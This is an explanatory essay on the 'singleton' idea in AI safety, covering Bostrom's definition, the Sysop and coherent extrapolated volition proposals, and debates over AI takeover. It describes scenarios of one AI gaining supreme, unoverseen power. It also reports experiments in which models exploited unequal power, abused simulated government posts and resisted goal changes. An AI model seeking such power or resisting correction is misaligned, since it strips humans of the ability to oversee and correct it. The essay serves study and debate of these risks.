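# The singleton in AI safety thought, from Friendly AI to pluralist governance

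## What a singleton is

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from mathematics, where it means a set with one member. He used it briefly in the appendix to *Existential Risks* (2002), a paper on dangers that could end humanity or permanently cut short its prospects. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines the term, gives examples and argues that a singleton will probably come about.

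The definition does not mention computers. Writers on artificial intelligence adopted the term because they expected AI to produce a singleton, and their reasoning depends on a few other terms. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, written in the late 1990s, Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intelligence that surpasses the best humans in practically every way, including social skills and general wisdom. Usage has changed little since. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) describes an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to far stronger AI, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) summarises the argument for a fast takeoff from Bostrom's later work, which is that a machine as intelligent as its designers could design a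 better machine, which could then design a better one again. Petersen adds that there is no special reason to expect the end product to share human goals. Alignment is the work of making sure that an AI shares those goals, or at least acts as people intend.

The outcome of a takeoff is unipolar if one project pulls far enough ahead to hold decisive power, and multipolar if several actors of comparable strength come through together. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson did much to set the terms of the argument over these outcomes. Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, expected one AI to race ahead and wanted it to be benevolent. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, doubted that one would take a sudden lead and disliked the talk of winning. They debated on a shared blog in 2008, and the collected exchange by Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues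 places Hanson's "Total Tech Wars" immediately before Yudkowsky's "Singletons Rule OK".

### The definition and its reach

Bostrom gives the agency at the top two powers. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Both are abilities, so an agency that could tax the whole world but never does still qualifies.

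Taken literally, the first power may be more than any agency could have. The blog Technically Exists made this objection in *Singletons and universal inevitable threats* (2018), using the idea of an inevitable threat, which eliminates an agency whatever the agency does, though perhaps after a long delay. *Existential Risks* describes a possible example, since Bostrom accepts there that the reachable universe is finite and that any civilisation will eventually exhaust its resources or lose them to decay. The definition still works if "threats" means only rivals, rebels and anything else that could take the agency's place, and Bostrom's examples fit this narrower meaning.

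He also writes that all singletons share one essential property, the ability to solve global coordination problems. These are situations, such as arms races, in which everyone would gain if all held back but no party can safely hold back alone. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* includes this property in the definition. Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, summarizes the book's definition as a single global decision-making agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems.

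Many arrangements could be a singleton, including a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine that no one else could threaten or thwart, or a "transcending upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced until it dominates the world. Two further examples have no ruler. In one, all sufficiently advanced cultures come to hold the same basic values, and the agency consists of those values and everyone who holds them. In the other, a moral code spreads because it instructs its followers to favour fellow followers. Once enough people have adopted the code and can tell who keeps it, outsiders gain by joining, and eventually everyone joins. The EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, condenses these cases into a requirement that humanity "behave roughly like a coherent agent".

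Bostrom's definition is broad, but it includes a moral code only if the code prescribes enough to produce coordinated, goal-oriented behaviour across world society. A commenter under Yudkowsky's 2008 post, *singletons rule ok*, overlooked this condition when replying to someone who had raised the moral code that in that case "we are already in a singleton". Existing international norms affect how states behave, but they have not ended arms races, and a singleton could. The condition is a matter of degree, however, and Bostrom does not say how much coordination is enough.

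A singleton need not be one mind issuing orders. Bostrom wrote that it could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and that its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its policy. A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions such as security, and might even increase diversity on purpose if that served its goals. Bostrom warned against assuming that a singleton would have the vices of large human bureaucracies.

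Later writers often overlook how broad Bostrom's concept is. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) presents his singleton as a centralised intelligence that dominates all decision-making, then objects that rigid top-down control creates pressure to destabilise it and that nature favours decentralised networks. This may be a strong argument against one dictatorial AI, but it doesn't apply to a world federation or a code that nobody commands, which can also be singletons. Every version is open to the objection that the variety inside a singleton exists within limits the top agency could enforce, and that its inhabitants have nowhere outside to go.

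### Neighbouring ideas and hard cases

World government is the nearest familiar idea, but Bostrom calls it only one type of singleton among many. A world government that could not put down a serious revolt would not be a singleton, because it would lack the power to prevent threats to its own existence and supremacy.

A hegemon is the strongest state in a system of states, but it lives among rivals it cannot simply remove. The United States just after 1945 is an instructive case. Readers of Grace's summary disagreed about whether it could have dominated the world as the only atomic power. One thought it could have, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. In either case, the United States did not eliminate its rival. Grace's summary distinguishes between gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning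 a lead sufficient for world domination, and using it to form a singleton, which a project might or might not do.

A monopoly is narrower than a singleton, since a company that controls a market still operates under laws it did not make. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that an AI-discovered "superweapon" could give a state a "strategic monopoly", but this would be a lead of the kind Grace discusses, which the state would still have to turn into lasting control. Overwhelming AI capability does not create a singleton by itself either. Grace observes that copies of one AI might together outperform the rest of humanity while being controlled by different parties, as most technologies are, in which case there would be no single agency.

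A singleton is a lasting order, which distinguishes it from an AI takeover, an event. Humans could build a singleton without a takeover, and several AIs could seize power from humans and go on fighting each other without forming one. The two can also coincide, with grim results. *Singleton*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, the forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging, notes that a singleton need not support a civilisation and might obliterate it on coming to power.

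Bostrom names the League of Nations and the United Nations as the two most ambitious attempts so far at limited forms of world government. The UN Security Council can pass resolutions that bind every member state, but it is not a singleton. Any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, so the Council cannot act against them, and it has no army and levies no taxes. If the five came to want the same things and put their forces behind the Council's decisions, they would come close to being one agency by Bostrom's convergence route, with almost no change to the UN Charter.

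Two nuclear states that deter each other are not a singleton. Neither has the first power, because each lives under a threat it cannot remove. The pair is not a single agency either, because their shared rule forbids one act and leaves them free to compete in everything else. Yudkowsky made the same distinction when he described the alternative to a singleton as a future of many armed entities, each spending vast resources on defence and deterrence. *Superintelligence Strategy* is consistent with his vocabulary, if not his preference, in giving the name "Multipolar Strategy" to a plan modelled on Cold War deterrence. The two states would become a singleton if they bound themselves by a treaty neither could break and enforced it jointly on everyone else, but the definition does not specify when in that process they would become one.

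According to Bostrom, a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies or alien civilisations within reach. Many singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another. The relevant domain is therefore everything that can reach and harm the singleton, and a planetary singleton that let its colonies become independent would cease to be one.

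### Four separate claims

People who argue about singletons are often arguing about different claims. One person may predict that a singleton will form, while another may judge that a good one would be desirable. Others may make a strategic claim that someone should try to create one, or a claim about legitimacy, that someone has the right to do so. The following sections treat these four claims separately because evidence for one is seldom evidence for another.

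The singleton hypothesis is the prediction that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question in 2002 and again in his 2005 note, where he added that in his opinion the hypothesis is "more likely true than not". His main evidence is a historical trend towards higher levels of social organisation, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states, multinational organisations and regional alliances. He adds that surveillance, lie detection, better communication and AI might make a singleton easier to form, while widespread cryptography might make a centralised one harder to form.

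This trend gives the hypothesis modest support. It has produced bigger units and more ties between them, not a single unit at the top, and the number of sovereign states has risen since 1945. The United Nations began with 51 members and now has more than 190. Because the hypothesis is that a singleton will form "eventually", its absence by any given date cannot refute it. An older argument of Bostrom's, in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, offers a mechanism instead of a trend. He suggested that as civilisations gain power over the world and over their own desires, the few highest-level desires of influential agents will decide everything else, so different histories will converge on a small number of end states. His example was a made-up religion whose followers use new technology to hold their ground and win converts until they dominate the Earth. He offered the argument only as a sketch.

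Bostrom says a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, and he weighs the gains from coordination against the danger of making a whole civilisation depend on a single decision-maker. Yudkowsky went further in 2008 and called the future without a singleton "obviously abhorrent". But he then asked for something a little weaker, either a singleton or certain stable global properties that would be enough to prevent, for instance, the torture of captive minds in a remote star system. On that account, a singleton is valuable as a means to those properties, and anything else that secured them would do.

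Hanson's objection to a singleton concerned strategy more than value. In the comments he granted that it was not obvious we would reject a singleton if we could choose the sort we wanted, but he worried about the "total war" that creating one might require. Yudkowsky answered that he had advocated no war. He argued that whether the technology landscape gives the leader the option of becoming a singleton is a fact about technology, and that having the option does not mean using it to harm anyone. Hanson replied that if you announce an AI that will take over the world, the rest of the world will hear a declaration of war whatever your intentions, and if you have overestimated your AI the conflict will be real. Military writers have since raised the same problem. Zweibelson (2023), in a Marine Corps University journal, calls it the "singleton paradox", in which an AI singleton might free humanity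 from war or might set off a catastrophic war between those who have one and those still trying to build one.

Legitimacy would remain a problem even if the attempt were safe. Another commenter on the 2008 post asked who would write the singleton's constitution, and why anyone should trust that person not to become king. Someone replied that a properly designed AI need not be corrupted by power as humans are, but conceded that trusting the humans who set it up was "not simple". Even trustworthy founders would need some authority to act for people who never agreed to the project.

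Bostrom came closest to an answer in these early papers when he discussed a much smaller act. *Existential Risks* argues that a powerful nation or coalition may strike preemptively at a state that insists on developing a technology likely to destroy humanity. Persuasion must have failed first, the force must not exceed what the danger requires, and the state's people should perhaps be compensated afterwards. In such a case, he argued, the need to prevent extinction overrides sovereignty. This supports an emergency intervention with a limited aim, but Bostrom doesn't address who may govern the world once the emergency is over.

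## The Sysop scenario: one Friendly AI overseeing everyone

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), seven years before the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky described the single benevolent AI he hoped would come first. He used "Friendly AI" to mean a machine that makes plans in the real world and acts to benefit humans without harming them, however intelligent it becomes. He ruled out any design that depended on the AI staying weak or believing something false, and he thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain a superintelligence by force. Under these assumptions, human safety depends on the AI's goals.

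### From Transition Guide to Sysop

Yudkowsky called the first Friendly superintelligence the Transition Guide, because it would take humanity from the present world into whatever came next. He expected it to gain physical power quickly, for example by solving protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. It could then order custom DNA from one laboratory, have another make proteins from the DNA, and so get nanotechnology (machines built molecule by molecule) in about the time the laboratories took to fill the orders. The example now looks weaker, because DeepMind's AlphaFold program has predicted protein shapes accurately since 2020 and no such machines have followed, although Yudkowsky was imagining a mind with far wider abilities.

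He thought the Transition Guide would then probably build or become a "Sysop", short for the system operator who runs a shared computer. The Sysop would be an operating system for all the matter in the solar system. After developing nanotechnology, it would send microscopic machines across the Earth and let everyone either upload their minds into computers and receive a six-billionth share of the solar system, or stay on Earth as they were.

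Inhabitants could ask the Sysop for almost anything, including superintelligence for themselves. It would refuse to kill anyone, to give one person more than their share of resources, or to upload someone against their will. Yudkowsky called it "a living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself". He imagined a man who could reshape his own matter as he pleased and would get an error message only if he began building a weapon to fire at a neighbour's home. He admitted that the image sounded like a child's fantasy, but used it to argue that an all-powerful AI need not meddle.

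The Sysop forbids little, but enforcing even those few prohibitions requires extensive monitoring, including knowing what runs on every home computer. Yudkowsky expected that even if Earth became a refuge for people who wanted no part of the new world, the Sysop would keep an unobtrusive presence there to prevent anyone from using a home computer to create and torment an AI capable of suffering.

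### The deck of cards

Yudkowsky developed his case against a world of many independent powers by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most of Egan's humans live as software in "polises", computers a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds or more, and the polises coexist peacefully. Yudkowsky complained that Egan never explains why becoming free, immortal and rich would stop people fighting.

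Yudkowsky imagined many groups each building a seed AI, an AI designed to improve itself. Each AI becomes the operating system of its own polis, with its own definition of Friendliness. Most are good, and a few are evil but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one is an aggressor, and it consumes everyone not protected by an existing superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears.

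He gave no numbers, but the reasoning is easy to quantify. If each new AI independently has a probability *p* of being an aggressor, the chance that none of the first *n* is an aggressor is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that chance is about 50% after 69 AIs, 37% after 100 and 5% after 300. Cutting *p* to 0.1% raises the chance after 300 AIs to 74%, but it falls to 5% after about 3,000. Making each AI safer therefore delays the first aggressor, but one will almost certainly appear eventually if people never stop building AIs.

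The card analogy makes the argument look stronger than it is, because a full deck certainly contains the ace of spades, whereas nobody knows that the sequence of AIs contains an aggressor. The probability of eventually meeting one approaches certainty if *p* stays above some fixed level, but *p* may not do so if builders learn from experience. If the first AI carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however many AIs people build.

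The AIs' chances of becoming aggressors might also not be independent. If most polises ran copies of one design, a hundred AIs would be closer to one random draw than to a hundred, so the chance of no aggressor would be much higher than 37%. But a flaw in that design would appear in all the copies at once, so the danger would be more concentrated.

The argument also depends on attack being at least somewhat easier than defence. Yudkowsky thought that attack had become much easier than defence in the twentieth century, since no shield survives a direct hit from a nuclear weapon, but that at the limits of technology the balance "could go either way". In his story of the aggressor, existing superintelligences may have perfect defences, in which case only people outside them are lost. The aggressor could destroy every polis only if attack beat defence outright.

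Finally, the good AIs in the story never act together. They would usually outnumber a newcomer and have a head start on it, and they could agree to inspect each new AI before it grew strong. This is probably the best reply to the deck of cards, though it gives up some of the independence it is meant to defend. A coalition that could reliably stop every new aggressor would have something close to one of the two powers that define a singleton, though it might not control taxes or territory.

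The Sysop could itself become an aggressor. Building one AI with a 1% chance of doing so is much safer than building a hundred such AIs, which is the scenario's appeal. But if a hurried project had a 40% chance of getting its Sysop wrong, building it would be about as likely to produce an aggressor as building fifty AIs at 1% each, and nobody would be left to resist the Sysop.

### The hell polis

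Yudkowsky thought the moral problem would be worse if defence beats attack. The ruling class of some polis might create trillions of conscious minds in order to torture them, and nobody outside could get through its defences to help. Together with the argument that an aggressor could conquer the others if attack beats defence, this is meant to cover both possibilities.

The hell polis argument depends on three assumptions: that minds running on computers can suffer, that at least one ruler among very many would want them to, and that outsiders have no peaceful way to influence that ruler. Philosophers dispute the first. The deck of cards calculation also applies to the second. The third is plausible if a polis is self-sufficient, since threats to cut off trade would have no effect.

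Yudkowsky's solution was to run every community on top of the Sysop. People could still live in separate polises with their own rules, but the Sysop would step in if anyone tried to create and abuse another mind. This only works if the Sysop is in place before anyone else has impenetrable defenses. It also makes the Sysop the one power that no outsider can reach, so a cruel Sysop could turn the whole solar system into a hell polis. The case for the Sysop therefore depends heavily on whether power would change it.

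### Are only humans corrupted by power?

The Victorian historian Lord Acton wrote of human rulers that "power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely," in a letter that appears in Econlib's *The Acton-Creighton Correspondence*. Yudkowsky accepted this about humans but argued that it did not apply to minds in general, because the tendency to be corrupted by power evolved in humans.

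Yudkowsky asked readers to picture four equally able candidates for chief of a tribe. The first admits that he wants the perks. The second wants to serve the tribe and promises only to do as well as anyone else. The third wants the perks and lies about how well she would do. The fourth sincerely wants to serve and wrongly believes he would do far better than the rest. The fourth wins because the tribe is good at detecting lies and he believes what he says. Over many generations, this favours people who seek power while honestly believing that they do so for others. In a later post, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, he added that the resulting abuse doesn't have to be planned. People take power for reasons they believe in, and other inherited instincts then lead them to use it for their own benefit.

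He argued that an AI without this history would be no more likely to bend its beliefs in its own favour than in favour of a randomly chosen tadpole, though he granted that a malfunction might more often centre on some part of the AI's own mind than on a tadpole. He still saw no good reason for a Transition Guide not to race to the greatest power it could obtain, but he made this conclusion "strictly contingent" on the premise that only humans are corruptible.

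The evolutionary argument gives good reason not to expect human vanity in a machine, but much weaker reason to expect good behaviour from a powerful one, because an AI's conduct can change when its goals do not. As Yudkowsky explained in the same text, any intelligent agent has reason to cooperate with rough equals who can help or hurt it, even if its final goal is to exterminate humanity, and that reason disappears once it no longer needs them. Such an AI would seem to humans to have been corrupted by power, though its goal had never changed. Yudkowsky's remedy was to build in a friendliness that does not depend on any bargain, so safety would depend mostly on the AI's design.

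Power is also useful for many goals, whether or not an agent evolved to enjoy it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) used decision theory to analyse this idea and found "at least an element of truth" in it. He thought it might predict little in general, because it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its final goals. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, such as a Transition Guide. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that power's usefulness for many different goals does not establish that agents will pursue it, and that many writers have moved too quickly from the first claim to the second.

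Competition could supply the selection pressure that Yudkowsky thought only biology had supplied. *The Selfish Machine* summarises a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, who argues that rivalry among companies and militaries already subjects AI systems to natural selection and will make them selfish and eager to dominate. Yudkowsky had considered AIs that engineers breed deliberately, and thought they would probably not be selfish, because selfishness would not help an AI pass the tests that decide which designs survive. A commercial or military race is less controlled than deliberate breeding, and could produce selfish AIs without anyone in the race intending it.

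Today's language models weaken the premise in another way, since they learn from enormous quantities of human writing, including writing about rulers. In Borah's *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four copies of a model shared a pool worth $120. In each round an agent could take up to $30, and whatever remained doubled, up to the original $120, so the group could take $60 a round indefinitely. In one version a "king" moved last and could take everything that was left. Of the six models with detailed results, five sustained the pool for all twelve rounds in every run when the four agents were equals. With a king, only GPT-4o did so, while o3 sustained it in 40% of runs and the other four models never did. In the surviving runs that Borah examined closely, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share. The agents were playing to maximise their payoffs,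 however, so the results show models exploiting unequal power but don't show that power changed their goals. Each condition also had only five runs.

How an AI uses power also seems to depend on the institutions around it. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) placed models in simulated government posts under three invented constitutions and had another model look for abuses in the transcripts. It found at least one failure in 10% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's runs under the constitution with shared authority and collective oversight, and in 80% under one of the others. One small Qwen model failed in every run under all three. For the models that did not fail everywhere, the constitution made more difference than the choice of model. This is a difficulty for the Sysop scenario, because the Sysop would have no overseer.

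Other results are more favorable to the Sysop scenario. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a game in which players could contribute to a common fund, and found that Grok's cooperation rose from 16% to 100% once a manager could punish it. As Yudkowsky supposed, an enforcer can produce cooperation that a group of equals does not. They also found that when every player came from the same model family, the first manager to win an election stayed in power indefinitely. In *SysAdmin*, Azarm (2026) gave seven leading models the job of system administrator and saw very little spontaneous power-seeking across 2,800 tasks. Exploiting loopholes in instructions and resisting changes to goals were more pronounced problems. Resistance to goal changes would matter a great deal in a Sysop whose makers had made a mistake. None of these models had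 anything like a Sysop's power, so the experiments can show that the premise is unsafe to assume but not how a superintelligence would behave.

### A means that facts could overturn

Yudkowsky classed the Sysop as a subgoal, worth having only for its expected results, and not as a founding principle of Friendly AI. If someone showed that the deck of cards and the hell polis were not real problems, or that a Sysop would not solve them, his reason for favouring it would disappear. He also thought that programmers should give the AI its moral foundations but leave the Transition Guide to choose between a Sysop and a coalition of polises once it knew more than they did.

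Yudkowsky listed several claims that, if true, would lead a Friendly AI to set up many independent civilisations. Among them were that no single entity can be trusted with power, that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket, and that people's hatred of Sysops would cause more frustration than the hell polises would. He called all the claims on his list factual. Evidence could in principle bear on these three, but the list also included the claim that it is morally unacceptable to impose any one underlying moral rule on everyone, which no prediction about consequences could settle. Someone who objects to the Sysop because nobody consented to it is making a moral objection, and Yudkowsky's method leaves the AI to judge its weight.

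The openness Yudkowsky offered is limited mainly because the AI that stands to receive supreme power would also decide whether one AI can be trusted with it. He accepted this because he thought humans could not know what lay beyond the arrival of superintelligence, and he conceded that a Friendly AI might decide never to take the power. He had no more confidence in human referees, and expected a review board to do worse than the brightest researchers.

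### Goertzel's dissent

When *Creating Friendly AI* was published, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher designing a system called Novamente, called it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in years. Three years later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) set out a different choice, between an "AI Buddha" and an "AI Big Brother".

Goertzel's AI Buddha would improve itself without limit and follow a principle he called Voluntary Joyous Growth, which means maximising happiness, growth and choice together. He defined growth as an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. The AI Big Brother would be a steward somewhat smarter than humans that aimed to keep itself and humanity much as they are. It would analyse surveillance data, and perhaps scan people's brains, to stop anyone from building dangerous technology. Goertzel disliked this option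 but respected it. He thought people under a steward might live free of want and violence in small city-states of their own choosing, and that it could be the best course if self-improving AI turned out to be too dangerous. He tentatively preferred the Buddha, though he considered it riskier.

The Sysop polices everyone, as Big Brother would, and improves itself without limit, as the Buddha would, so it doesn't quite match either. Like Yudkowsky, Goertzel thought that fear of a power-mad AI came mostly from imagining machines as people, and that an AI would probably lust for power only if someone programmed it to.

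Goertzel's main disagreement with Yudkowsky was about which values could last. Yudkowsky wanted an AI to be "humane", to hold the values that humans wish they had, an idea he was about to develop into coherent extrapolated volition. Goertzel suspected that such a complicated set of human attitudes could not survive while an AI repeatedly rewrote itself, and that short, abstract principles such as joy, growth and choice had a better chance. He offered this as an intuition to test on simple self-modifying programs. His proposal, Voluntary Joyous Growth, has an obvious drawback, because it weighs choice against joy and growth. When two beings' wishes conflict, the AI sides with whichever choice brings more happiness and growth, so it could override a human's wishes in favor of a being that enjoys life more. People living under the Sysop, by contrast, would have rights that other people's happiness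 could not outweigh.

Goertzel also paid more attention to who would build the overseeing AI. He expected some power bloc to create a steward that served its own interests. He wanted researchers to study simpler AIs first, publish what they learned and educate the public before anyone chose a course. He opposed letting one person or a tiny research team choose the ethical principle, and doubted that an American-style vote was the best alternative. He left the question of how a broad group should decide for another essay.

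## Coherent extrapolated volition: whose values the AI would serve

If one Friendly AI is to oversee everyone, as in the Sysop scenario, somebody has to choose its goals. Yudkowsky (2004) proposed in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV) that the AI should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and thought better, and act on those wishes where they agree. CEV addresses only what an AI should aim at. Yudkowsky thought that giving an AI any goal without accidentally wiping out humanity was much harder than choosing the goal. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces.

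### Fred and the two boxes

Fred must choose between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. He guesses that it is in box A and decides to take that one, but the diamond is in box B. Since he wants the diamond, in a sense he also wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his volition. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked without helping him.

If Fred wants a diamond but doesn't know where it is, his volition is what he would choose if he knew. The step from what he chooses now is so small here that it is easy to miss. It is much larger if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is how to write a Friendly AI's code. He would first need years of education, and the code he wrote would depend on how his life went. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip is, but he would not want anyone to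 build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

Yudkowsky thought that people should seldom act on guesses about what someone else would want if better informed, because they guess badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. If the other person has heard the argument and still disagrees, that person's decision should stand. He allowed an AI to extrapolate people's wishes further, because an AI that grants literal wishes is more dangerous than a friend who does. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore needs an AI that predicts people's considered wishes far better than people can.

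### The definition, clause by clause

CEV extends this exercise to everyone alive. Yudkowsky stated it in what he called poetic terms and then explained each phrase:

- "Knew more" covers mistakes of fact, such as Fred's guess about the boxes.
- "Thought faster" covers what people would prefer after longer or cleverer thought. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week.
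- "Were more the people we wished we were" covers impulses that people disown. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred, and he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If his hatred faded he would be horrified at the plan, so his volition does not include the murder.
- "Had grown up farther together" means that the AI should model people influencing one another, since nobody forms their views alone in a padded cell.
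- "Converges rather than diverges" tells the AI to leave options open where the future depends on decisions that humanity has not yet made.
- "Cohere rather than interfere" tells it to act on wishes that reinforce one another across many people.
- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people a say in which of their own desires count.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" lets the whole procedure rewrite or replace itself.

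Yudkowsky used three further terms for the reliability of an extrapolation, which he admitted were ad hoc. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you had it and complain if you did not. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now. At short distance, you would agree as soon as you heard the explanation. At medium distance, you would need extensive education and argument before the wish seemed obvious, and at long distance you would find it incomprehensible.

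Coherence is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It is not majority rule. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity might counter a weak and muddled wish of 60%. He gave no formula, but a simple one reproduces the result. Each person's wish gets a score from 0 to 1 for strength, with a deduction for muddle, and the scores are added up. If the 60% average 0.1, their total is 6% of the maximum possible, while the 10% reach 9% if they average 0.9. Any such sum needs a common scale for comparing strength of feeling between people, which Yudkowsky did not supply. The sum also gives extra weight to fanatics, unless their convictions weaken as they learn more.

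Yudkowsky set a higher bar for making things happen than for preventing them. He imagined an 80% probability that our distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thought this might not be a reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the young AI would leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or carry out a controlled shutdown, rather than guess.

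### A starting point that can replace itself

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", where a dynamic is a procedure that turns knowledge about people into an account of what they want. It is initial because it would work out what arrangement humanity would choose, which might be another kind of superintelligence, a legislature or a constitution. If people's extrapolated wishes were that nobody should act on their extrapolated wishes, the system would replace itself or shut down.

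Yudkowsky hoped that CEV would also give humanity a temporary space in which to grow up. It would choose a few background rules, simple enough for everyone to learn, and leave the details of individual lives alone. As people grew wiser and their decisions came to match their volitions, their direct votes could take over. The system would be a singleton while it ran, since nobody could overrule it. It would choose its own successor, which might or might not be a singleton.

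Two days after finishing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant future, which he called "a Nice Place to Live". Part of the confusion was in the rules about how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. If they applied from the start, humanity might never agree enough to move far from the programmers' first version. Compromise was a special problem because it would be almost impossible to abolish if people had to compromise on how to abolish it. He now thought that a strong enough win might have to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, and he kept the rules in the starting version only on the condition that they didn't block such changes. He left the mistake in the published text and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

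This partial withdrawal affected some of the proposal's most attractive features. The rules he demoted let a determined minority hold off a lukewarm majority and required less agreement for a "no" than for a "yes". Without them, humanity can more easily correct the programmers' errors, but a large bloc can also more easily remove protections.

### Keeping the programmers from ruling the world

CEV was Yudkowsky's answer to the charge that whoever programs the first superintelligence will rule the world. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He tested this principle by imagining that al-Qaeda programmers were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He argued that he and they would each advise the other to look beyond their present morality instead of programming it in, and to include everyone in the world.

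Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, illustrates the same point with two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would want an AI programmed with the other's figure or with the average, but they could agree on one that weighs the evidence by sound statistical rules. The comparison explains why people might accept a method before they know its result, but it supports the method's correctness less well, because physicists can measure electrons and nobody has a comparable measurement of what humanity would want.

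Yudkowsky's proposal let the programmers stop the AI but not direct it. They could call it off at any point before setting it irrevocably in motion, leaving humanity no worse off than before. If CEV failed, they could try another definition of what humanity wants, but he suggested a limit of about three tries, which amounts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). Trying sixteen definitions in search of a good one would be rigging the result.

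Yudkowsky also refused to write a bill of rights into CEV. A reader, Christian Rovner, worried that nothing in CEV prevented a majority from coercing a minority. Yudkowsky replied that either humanity has the power to decide or the programmers do, and that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. He expected people's extrapolated wishes to put a bill of rights into whatever came next. Rovner proposed a libertarian alternative in which the AI would serve each person's volition separately, but Yudkowsky thought this was a trap. He argued that a collective procedure could later give everyone a private sphere, while an individual one would leave nobody able to change the rules between spheres. An individual procedure might also follow a six-month-old's present wishes literally, and so never let the infant become a normal human being.

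Yudkowsky acknowledged that this refusal carries a risk. If 80% of people turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might allow anyone with enough computing power to create innocent minds and torture them, since this would do the majority no harm. They might also vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He called this "a real possibility". A majority could therefore permit the hell polis that the Sysop was meant to prevent.

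### Would human wishes agree?

Yudkowsky thought that many disagreements rest on mistakes of fact, poor reasoning or impulses that people would like to lose, so extrapolation would reduce disagreement. He also argued that hatreds tend to cancel out while goodwill adds up. For example, Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other want opposite things, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well. This argument is only suggestive, because hatreds also add up when many groups hate the same small minority.

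His other reply was that CEV does not assume people agree. In a remark quoted in LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he explains that "coherent" specifies which wishes the AI should act on. Where people's wishes lead to several different end points, the AI should keep them all available. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want to become paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent them from being turned into paperclips and let people choose their own toppings. If an extrapolation found no agreement even on survival, the most likely explanation would be a bad method.

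*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a post on LessWrong, denies that there is anything definite to extrapolate. It compares a hunter who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to prove a conjecture. Under other circumstances the hunter might have been the scientist, but the post argues that it makes no sense to say he "really" wanted to prove theorems all along. The post adds that a singleton would change people's values by existing, because curiosity fades when an oracle already has every answer. One commenter replied that dependence on circumstances makes the question harder to answer but does not mean it has no answer. Another pointed out that CEV asks what a wiser you would advise for you, not what it would want for itself, just as people often recommend films that they have no wish to see again.

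The replies help, but they do not show that extrapolation has only one answer. Commenters on a 2026 post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, discussed acquired tastes such as coffee and blue cheese. Someone who dislikes them now would enjoy them after persevering, but would not miss them if they never started. Both outcomes are stable, and which one a person reaches depends on the order of events. If moral tastes work the same way, the result of an extrapolation depends partly on the path the AI simulates, and somebody has to choose that path. CEV is easiest to defend for wishes that nearly everyone shares, such as the wish to survive, but an AI could discover those without much extrapolation.

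### The power to choose the procedure

Yudkowsky conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". Different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He was content with this as long as the results were good places to live. He also thought that choosing between mathematical procedures left much less room for self-dealing than choosing between political programmes.

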